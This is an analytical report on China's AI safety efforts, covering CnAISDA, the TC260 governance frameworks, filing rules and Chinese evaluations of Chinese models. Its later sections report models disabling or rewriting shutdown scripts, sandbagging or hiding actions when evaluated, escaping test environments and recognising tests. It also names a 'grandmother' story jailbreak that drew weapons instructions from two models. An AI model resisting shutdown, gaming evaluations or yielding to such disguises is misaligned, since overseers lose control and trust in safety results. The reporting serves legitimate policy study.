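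More than 70 people attended the July meeting, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Xue's institute co-hosted the meeting and described it in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Yao also presented Tsinghua's progress in automating the evaluation of frontier models, and argued that shared standards and reproducible tests would build trust. Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's AI safety work is.

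Foreign experts still came, and the speakers had technical work to show them, but that work belonged to Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. One topic for open discussion was the role of AI safety research institutions, which suggests that CnAISDA's own role was still unsettled seventeen months after its launch. CnAISDA said it planned to continue research on evaluation, promote safety standards and talk to foreign institutes, but it gave no dates and named no projects.

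CnAISDA's members and experts have done much more under their own names than through the association. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. They proposed international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models when someone identifies a catastrophic risk. Their proposal is more specific than anything in CnAISDA's founding text. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen became chair of a new AI safety group at China's main AI standards committee, with Wei Kai as one of the vice-chairs. A national standards group can shape what companies do, and CnAISDA has no comparable power. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* and *AI Safety in China #26* cover these developments in detail without mentioning CnAISDA.

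Not all members share the founders' priorities. In a November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control over human-level AI medium-to-low priority. It accepted that the harm could be very severe but considered it unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. That position is defensible, but much less urgent than Yao's warning that humanity will be eliminated if it does nothing.

The Chinese government can set up an international organisation quickly when it really wants one. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global body for AI cooperation. A year later, two days before CnAISDA's evening meeting, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general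 attended the signing and that Xi gave a speech the next day. The new organisation's original aims were mostly to share AI's benefits and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. CnAISDA gained no visible resources in the same twelve months.

CnAISDA looks more like a low-commitment way for China to join international AI safety discussions than a first step toward stronger commitments. Its two best-documented events since Paris took place a year apart at an international conference, in front of foreign guests. Its founders may still have influenced the state, but if so, they seem to have done it through standards committees and advisory posts, most of which they could have held without CnAISDA.

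### Applying the four questions to CnAISDA

CnAISDA cannot order a company to test or withhold a model, and it has no known authority to commit the Chinese government, although its leaders say that it represents China. A foreign institute that reached an agreement with it would depend on whichever member agreed to do the work. Tsinghua could share a benchmark, for example, and CAICT could ask companies for information, but neither could promise that DeepSeek would delay a release.

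The people and organisations behind CnAISDA have committed very little to it. The members lent some staff time and their names, and the founders risked a little of their standing with officials who care more about growth. The British government has to fund its institute every year, which is an instalment cost in Quek's sense. The Chinese government has not disclosed any similar funding for CnAISDA.

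CnAISDA's existence is weak evidence of official concern about catastrophe, because a government that was indifferent to catastrophe but disliked being excluded from the international network might well have approved a similar body. The founders' decision to write about existential risk in Paris, where the subject had become unpopular, is better evidence, but of what the founders believe. The government's willingness to let them do so in China's name is also some evidence of official concern, though giving permission required little of it.

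Outsiders can see very little of the follow-through. Closed meetings may help people speak frankly and could have produced useful contacts, but outsiders can't count those contacts or judge their effect. Acting on Yao's call for reproducible evaluations would be a good place to start. CnAISDA's members already have the staff to test a named Chinese model. If the association published such a test in enough detail for the British or Singaporean institute to repeat it, foreigners could check the results.

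## Chinese laws, standards and leaders' speeches

Unlike CnAISDA, the Chinese state can stop a company from launching a model, and it already makes developers pass a test before they offer a chatbot to the public. If it feared catastrophe, it could use the same power to require tests for dangerous abilities. So far it has used that power mainly to control content, although China's leaders now talk about loss of control over AI much more openly than they did in 2024.

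### What the leaders have said

In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system in one phrase of a long Party resolution. A new National Emergency Response Plan, released on 25 February 2025, listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on public security, at which Xi Jinping described AI safety as part of national security. The session grouped it with disaster prevention and the safety of food and drugs. Concordia AI treats both events as follow-through on the plenum's call.

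Leaders' phrases matter because their subordinates use them to guess which proposals will be welcome. Samm Sacks of New America writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference that officials on stage used careful language that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. A ministry that wants money for AI testing can cite the plenum, and a rival ministry will find it awkward to object. But the plenum's phrase doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

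Ding Xuexiang is one of China's seven most senior leaders and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. At Davos on 21 January 2025, he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". According to Concordia AI, top officials rarely apply the term to a specific risk, and its earlier uses in finance were associated with concrete government action.

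However, Ding was speaking to foreigners while American companies were ahead. A country that is behind in a race gains if the leader slows down, so it has reason to condemn racing whether or not it plans to race. Ding also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. This comparison supports developing AI quickly as well as safely.

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 is stronger evidence, because he was addressing Chinese officials as well as foreign guests. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the *Forum* that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had used the term in January, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, adds that leaders used to put safety near the bottom of their remarks on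 AI, if they mentioned it at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place and called for an early-warning system.

Xi also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had been using these terms in its documents since 2025, so they seem to have passed from the experts to Xi's speech. Two months after the speech, the committee wrote that it was seeking answers to four "questions of the times" about AI. These were probably Xi's questions, since he had opened the speech by asking how people should get along with thinking machines. Technical experts and leaders in China evidently borrow from each other, which makes it hard to tell who is persuading whom.

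Arcesati doubts that the leaders share AI safety researchers' fear of systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that used human control in a broader sense, to mean preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. In November the journal warned much more bluntly that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slowing down, however, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

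*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering" a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated approach to slowing frontier development. The dismissal need not contradict *Qiushi*. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as mostly seeing AI as powerful but governable, and people with that view can take the danger seriously and still see no need to stop. The ministry may also have suspected that a slowdown would preserve America's lead.

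Leaders also want growth, and they give much clearer orders about it than about safety. China Media Project points out that the State Council has set a target of 70% AI penetration into the economy and society within two years. It argues that provincial governments have often sacrificed safety to meet such demands, for example by ignoring environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. It is also much easier to show that a provincial official has missed a 70% target than that the official has failed to keep AI "controllable".

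### What a company must do before launch

China's main binding control on AI models is a filing requirement. China Media Project explains that a company can't legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the Cyberspace Administration and met the regulator's standards. Interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use.

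Under the standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, the company has to filter its training data, label data in a prescribed way and assess its own model. The assessment uses the bank of at least 2,000 mostly political and legal questions described earlier. The questions must cover every kind of content the service generates, in every language it supports.

There are no public figures for what all this costs. Running the questions is probably the least expensive part. If a reviewer needed five minutes per answer (an invented figure), 2,000 answers would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. Filtering the training data would cost far more, and waiting for the regulator might too, especially for companies that like to release a model within days of finishing it. A large company can absorb these costs more easily than a start-up.

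CSET lists algorithm registration rules among its examples of sunk costs, and by that standard Beijing has sent a costly signal. The government accepts slower launches and less useful chatbots to control their output. It has restricted companies for other reasons too. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports a ban on AI partners for children. Beijing therefore can't plausibly claim to be unable to burden its AI industry.

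Filing does little to make a model safe in the sense that concerns foreign governments. In late 2025 China Media Project got DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives. It used an old trick, wrapping the request in a story about a grandmother, and needed about five minutes. The British AI Security Institute had reported that some models took up to seven hours to break. OpenAI had long since blocked the trick, and it closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt.

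These were a journalist's tests of two companies' models, not a systematic comparison, and some of the recipes may be available elsewhere. They still show that a service can operate legally in China even though a simple disguise gets weapons requests past its safeguards. A bank of direct questions would easily miss this weakness, because the model might refuse them all.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

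In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, which now mentions AI for the first time. In a new article, the state promises to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the article adds no new legal requirements. Regulators could cite it if they write stricter rules later.

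A comprehensive AI law could have gone further. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft, but in March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI that year. Concordia AI concluded that an overarching law was distant. The timing suggests that one reason was Beijing's eagerness not to hold back its AI industry after DeepSeek's success two months earlier. Still, dropping the law wasn't a decision against frontier safety in particular, since scholars' drafts had also dealt with copyright, liability and much else. China also often regulates a new technology through a series of narrow rules before it passes a general statute.

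The subject came up again in July 2026, when Xi called in a speech for new AI laws and regulations. The contents page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists an October brief on expert drafts of an AI law. Briefs from the same month also cover new Chinese export controls on AI, which Concordia AI did not expect to end the release of open weights. Export controls can burden developers, but they are poor evidence of concern about catastrophe. When the Chinese press was discussing restrictions on foreign access to open models that summer, Arcesati couldn't tell whether officials were worried about dangerous AI or about losing valuable know-how.

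### Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains Chinese officials' most detailed writing on catastrophic risks. TC260 has published an edition every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

| Edition | Released | What it covers or adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Risks within AI systems and risks from their use, including help with biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control |
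| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Wider effects on society, such as lost jobs; principles for grading risks; a principle on preventing loss of control; misuse of open models |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate treatment of AI agents and robots; models that deceive evaluators; cyberattacks that AI systems start themselves; AI that improves itself |

TC260 said its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus at home and abroad. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that even this first edition discussed frontier risks at some length.

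The second edition added a separate principle on loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory quoted in China Daily, called the move from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the finer classification of risks and the new grading principles as the most significant changes.

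The framework's second edition warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but in response proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from open models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this unsatisfying but thought it significant that the drafters had acknowledged the danger at all, given how much Chinese companies rely on open release. According to China Media Project, an expert also gave a commercial motive in an official commentary on the same edition, writing that the framework would help to "gain international trust" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

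TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about what models might do. It cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, in some cases by altering the shutdown script, and of models that performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done when they noticed they were being evaluated. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, probably a reference to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that summer. The framework concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control AI systems, interrupt them and trust safety test results.

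In the preface, the drafters go further. They write that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of its progress will exceed human foresight and control. This language is close to that of the scientists' dialogues. It is hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners because it appears in Chinese in an official document whose main readers are Chinese companies and regulators, although the same volume includes an English translation.

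The framework covers many risks besides catastrophic ones. The same chapter discusses models that deceive their evaluators, made-up answers, biased training data and foreign export controls, which the drafters classify as a supply-chain risk. They also criticise closed models because outsiders can't easily audit the safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. The criticism of open models applies directly to the Chinese companies that publish their best models.

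The statement of principles calls innovation in AI the "first priority", a formula the first edition also used in 2024. The same sentence gives development and safety equal weight and makes preventing risk the starting point and final aim of the whole framework, so the phrase "first priority" does not prove that the warnings are insincere. Officials write this way to avoid choosing between development and safety, and the sentence does not settle whether a company should delay a profitable model because of an uncertain danger.

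### What force the framework has

The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as guidance in an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But Wen also called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, and a company that ignored it would be at risk if something later went wrong. Wen also thought that following it could win customers' trust.

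A committee's document can become binding in practice when a regulator adopts it. TC260 also oversaw the standard that sets out the 2,000 questions. That standard is formally a recommendation, but companies can't easily ignore it because the Cyberspace Administration uses it to judge filings. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator keeps its influence over AI through the committee's yearly updates. The Cyberspace Administration could change the filing standard to test for deception or help with biological weapons without waiting for the legislature.

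The third edition could be a step in that direction. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release, lists companies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration among the organisations that helped write it. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at that centre, admitted that China still lacked routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun, whose research institute also took part, described an evaluation system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks could give the framework force if they covered the behaviour its drafters describe and companies had to hold back models that failed.

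More specific standards are planned. TC260's January 2025 draft map included 24 current and planned standards, some of them on loss of control, safety alignment and guardrails. In 2026 a report from the committee proposed eight standards for AI agents, six of them for the next one or two years, including one on security testing. Concordia AI expects a general security framework for agents to come first. Much of this work concerns agents that leak data or misuse someone's permissions, which are problems businesses already have.

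### The industry ministry's benchmark

*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that, in a separate project, a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies and experts on 13 July 2026 to help build a safety benchmark, with applications due the next day. The centre wrote that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs.

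The benchmark will measure content safety, alignment with human values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will use automated stress tests and human reviewers to look for made-up answers, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This would improve on a list of direct questions and might have caught the grandmother trick.

Under the notice, the benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories. The Cyberspace Administration's standard has the same numbers, so the ministry's centre has probably reused the existing list. If so, the benchmark will test for roughly the same risks, but more thoroughly. Neither the six dimensions nor the examples in the notice include help with biological weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks or resistance to shutdown.

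### Must a Chinese laboratory test for dangerous capabilities?

SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted Chinese safety disclosures, claims that a Chinese laboratory can satisfy every rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. The published rules largely support this claim. The filing standard tests a model's outputs, the amended Cybersecurity Law adds no duties, the frameworks are guidance, and the ministry was still looking for partners for its benchmark in July.

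Some of the 31 risks, such as promoting terrorism and endangering national security, come close to covering dangerous capabilities. A company may well ask its model how to build a bomb, but this only tests whether the model refuses. A model could be capable of helping a skilled person make a dangerous virus and still pass. If its weights were open, anyone who removed the safeguards would have a dangerous tool whose capabilities the developer had never measured.

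Recent events offer some evidence against SemiAnalysis's view, but it is mostly about what may happen next. Concordia AI lists a September 2026 brief about the AI regulator flagging loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Chinese regulators also instruct companies privately, so they may already have asked for such tests. As of early December 2026, however, no published rule seems to require them.

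Official attention has also been uneven. A government white paper on arms control in late 2025 warned about combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but Concordia AI found that the paper did not address biological, nuclear or cyber misuse. A government with a settled plan for catastrophic risks would probably have covered more.

Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged behind, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it was enough to regulate applications. That made a slow start reasonable in 2023, when someone who wanted a dangerous model would have looked for an American one. The same approach is much less reasonable now that Zhipu has chosen to delay a model because of its hacking ability, a step the published rules did not require.

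### The Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also made promises to other countries. At the July 2025 World AI Conference, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible", in a translation quoted by MIRI. One of the plan's 13 points deals mainly with AI safety, and it supports risk testing, sharing information about threats and emergency responses. Most of the others concern innovation, infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. The plan has no inspectors or penalties and does not require Chinese companies to do anything.

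The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding countries, is more substantial, since China has to host it and keep it running. But its founders include no major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China pitched the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Schaefer sees the organization as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to persuade poorer countries to build on Chinese technology.

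The organisation's members can also help China argue against American restrictions. In September 2026 Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as criticism of American controls on advanced chips, which Xi wanted loosened. In Washington the next day, Xi made a remark about keeping AI under human control that closely matched what several speakers had told the Council.

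Promises made for diplomatic reasons can still carry some weight. Lu suggests that China can't lead credibly without engaging with concerns that other countries share, and a government that repeats a promise to 28 partners for years may be embarrassed to be the source of a disaster. Geopolitechs expected the organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, and TC260 names the organisation in the 2026 framework as an authoritative platform for cooperation. But its members joined mainly to get access to AI, so they are unlikely to punish China for releasing a powerful free model too early, and many would complain if China held one back.

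### The four questions applied to the state

The Cyberspace Administration can set binding rules for every company that offers AI to the Chinese public, and it must follow Xi's orders. TC260's recommendations aren't binding unless a regulator requires companies to follow them. None of them answers to foreigners, so Beijing could tighten a safety rule this year and quietly drop it next year.

The state has given up very little by making speeches and publishing frameworks. The filing regime has placed a heavy burden on companies, but it is evidence of how much Beijing cares about political control and the safety of ordinary users. For frontier safety, the visible investment so far is the time officials and experts spend writing standards. The state has not publicly blocked or delayed a model over the risk that terrorists could misuse it or that humans could lose control of it.

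A Chinese government that did not fear an AI catastrophe would still censor chatbots, seek support from developing countries and promise to keep AI controllable. It would have had less reason to tell Chinese companies that models are deceiving their evaluators, or to let the Party's theory journal warn about human survival, because such warnings could alarm the public and strengthen the case for rules that slow the industry. The warnings therefore make it more likely that some people in the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence that those people would prevail over officials responsible for meeting growth targets.

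Outsiders can follow this part of the record better than most because China publishes its laws, standards and lists of filed services, though not the test results behind each filing. A real change would be easy to recognise because the Cyberspace Administration would add a specific test to the filing standard, such as whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and block the launch of any model that failed it.

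## Chinese tests of Chinese models

No published Chinese rule seems to require tests for dangerous abilities, but some Chinese institutions run them and publish what they find. Doing so can be better evidence of concern than a pledge. Testing takes researchers and computing power, and it has to be repeated as new models come out, which makes it an instalment cost in Quek's sense. A tester that publishes a bad result about a famous Chinese company may also lose that company's goodwill or annoy officials who are proud of it.

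Some safety tests address risks other than catastrophe. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, which the newsletter ChinAI rated the best of three Chinese evaluations for regular updates. Its 2026 round includes tests of coding models, smartphones and development platforms, which would be more useful to buyers than to people worried about catastrophic risks such as pandemics. In March 2025, researchers from Beihang University and the security company 360 published *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which they called the first comprehensive safety evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It covered unsafe content, which Chinese companies already have to check for.

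### The framework of July 2025

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. Its thresholds are red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings based on concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

Assessors judge how close a model is to a line by considering where people will use it (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm (the threat source) and what the model can do (the enabling capability). Suppose the unacceptable outcome is an epidemic that someone starts on purpose. A model that can spot mistakes in a laboratory procedure has one of the enabling capabilities. The same model poses less risk if only vetted biologists can use it through a monitored service than if anyone can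 download it.

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. A green model is suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk, much as under the Seoul commitments.

### Eighteen models and no red lines crossed

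The laboratory tried the framework out on 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives these results:

| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking exercises; carrying out an attack without help | No model crossed the yellow line |
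| Biological and chemical risks | Correcting laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's aims while pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line |
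| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

The testers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks in most models, and wrote that they would need detailed threat modelling to say more. They also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually worsening in newer models.

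Some of the green results probably reflect limited ability more than good behaviour. The same paper reports scores on GAIA, a test of tasks that require several steps and outside tools. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest at 61.2 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 50.3, but none of Alibaba's six models scored above 34. A model that often fails at ordinary tasks like these is unlikely to copy itself to another machine successfully, and its green result may not hold for the next model.

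The yellow zone calls for controlled deployment, but all eight Chinese models had open weights, so the developer of a yellow-zone model could no longer control its deployment.

AI Frontiers called the framework and tests a significant step forward for China, where there had been little work on risks such as deception by AI systems or help with weapons of mass destruction. It still judged the field far less developed there than in the United States and Britain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the risks studied and the methods converging with those in American and British testing. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's free testing software, which makes it easier for foreigners to repeat some of the work.

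### The 2026 tests and version 2.0 of the framework

The laboratory followed its first report with an update, which makes it less likely that the first was only a gesture for the foreigners visiting Shanghai that July. The update, Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), was published in February 2026 with 21 named authors and covers 13 newer models. Eight were again Chinese, but this time they came from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent as well as Alibaba, and none came from DeepSeek.

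The update extends five of the seven areas but has no new work on biology, chemistry or collusion. The team expanded its cyberattack test to 32 simulated environments. In separate hacking exercises, models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult problems but consistently failed when they had to plan far ahead, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake. The deception experiments were more worrying, because models became dishonest about unrelated subjects too when only 1–5% of their training data was flawed.

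Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. With one training method, models' opinions shifted up to 62% less under the influence of others, and the models did not become less capable. Reminding AI agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits picked up from their own memories and tools. A laboratory that only wanted to look responsible could have stopped at measuring the risks, so this work is a slightly better sign than the rankings.

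Other Chinese groups also test for frontier risks. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing and the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced a benchmark for these risks, Tong, Zhao and colleagues' *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026). Concordia AI runs a public platform that tracks the risks of leading models, and launched a second version in July 2026. In its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A year earlier, the Shanghai laboratory had found no model above the yellow line for cyber offence. The two projects use different scales, but a rise in risk is plausible, since Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 over its hacking ability in August 2026.

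The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI have since replaced their framework with version 2.0. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the new version keeps the red and yellow lines, with specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Its six stages are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

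Many of its procedures assume that the developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. Developers can't do these things once the weights are public, so Tse and colleagues wrote a companion for open models in November 2026. They argue that an open model should trigger concern at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because no later safeguard will reduce the risk. They also add how well society could withstand the harm to the three considerations from 2025.

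Three of the companion's authors work at Zhipu, and the document is much closer to the safety framework Zhipu promised in Seoul than anything the company published about GLM-5.3. But it does not claim to settle every conflict between openness and safety, and because it offers guidance to open-weight developers in general, it is not a promise by Zhipu about its next model.

### Two autumn tests of DeepSeek's models

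In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. DeepSeek had released the model ten days earlier, and in its first week it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Fangcun tested whether an AI agent using the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

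AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios that involved blackmail and dangerous tools. However, when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

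The fall from 39% to 2% is encouraging because a simple instruction nearly always worked. But safety depended on somebody thinking to give that instruction. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the model's tendency to finish a job could still override caution.

Fangcun received no money or free computing time from DeepSeek and used the same public interface as any customer. DeepSeek did commission the test that Concordia AI ran a month later. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no part in designing, running, interpreting or approving the evaluation.

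Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 with its predecessor from April and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI. It tested cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the leading open and closed models in all five. The model could help users find and exploit security flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory work easier for people who lack the knowledge.

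The safeguards had improved a lot since April but were still fragile. When attackers adapted their methods to get around the safeguards, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which a company can add to its own service, restored between 18 and 47 points. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

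These shutdown results cast some doubt on the open-weight companion that Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu in the same month. They left loss of control out of the companion because they saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that danger worse. But downloaded weights come without the guardrails, so the 40% figure would apply to them. This is a single simulated test of one model and may not count as substantial evidence, but it suggests that releasing weights does make the danger worse.

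Concordia AI's 40% is very close to Fangcun's 39%, but this is partly a coincidence. The groups tested different models, and an instruction lowered Fangcun's figure, while guardrails lowered Concordia AI's. Still, two Chinese groups with different funding found resistance to shutdown in models from the same Chinese company. When TC260 warned about this behaviour in its September framework, it cited industry reports. By the end of November, there was also evidence from Chinese tests of Chinese models.

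### Models that recognise a test

Both groups warned that the models often seemed to know they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its tests of shutdown and misaligned agent behaviour, and advised caution about those results. Its 40% and 12% results are therefore among the least certain in the assessment. Concordia AI also noticed that the model tended to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though it found few actual shortcuts.

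Awareness of being tested is fairly new in Chinese models. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with fictional scenarios in which someone threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level. According to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80%.

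The usual fear is that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards, which would make the published failure rates too low. The rates could also be too high, because a model that decides a scenario is fiction may play along and do something it would not do to a real company. Testers can't tell which is happening from the failure rate alone, and outsiders who only send questions through an interface have few other ways to find out.

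In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua security centre, Dong suggests ways around this dependence on trust. Developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and could use cryptography to prove facts to outsiders without revealing the model's weights. Records of real use would be especially helpful here, since a model may behave differently when it is being tested. But they would require the developer's cooperation, which Fangcun did not have.

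### Whether a result has changed a release

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have delayed, changed or withdrawn a model because of an outside Chinese test. The Shanghai laboratory's two rounds of tests covered models that were already available. Fangcun published its results after the model it tested had become the most popular on OpenRouter. Zhipu did delay GLM-5.3, but because of abilities that it reported itself.

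The commissioned assessment came too late to affect DeepSeek's main service. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash until a new Pro model was ready. It explained that V4.1 Flash was better, faster and cheaper, and did not mention safety. Concordia AI's results appeared more than ten weeks after the switch. They were still useful to anyone running V4 Pro on their own computers, but a bad result would have harmed DeepSeek much less than one about its current product.

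DeepSeek's 3 December policy on releasing weights may be the first sign of influence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy refers to red lines from version 2.0 of the framework. The policy came out a week after the assessment. DeepSeek could hardly have written 12 pages in response to the results in that time, though it may have seen them before they were published. More likely, the company ordered the test and wrote the policy as parts of the same effort.

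### The four questions applied to the tests

The testers cannot impose binding rules on anyone else. Their best route to that power is through standards, because the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety group at the standards committee TC260. The group's vice-chairs include people from a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. At its first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results.

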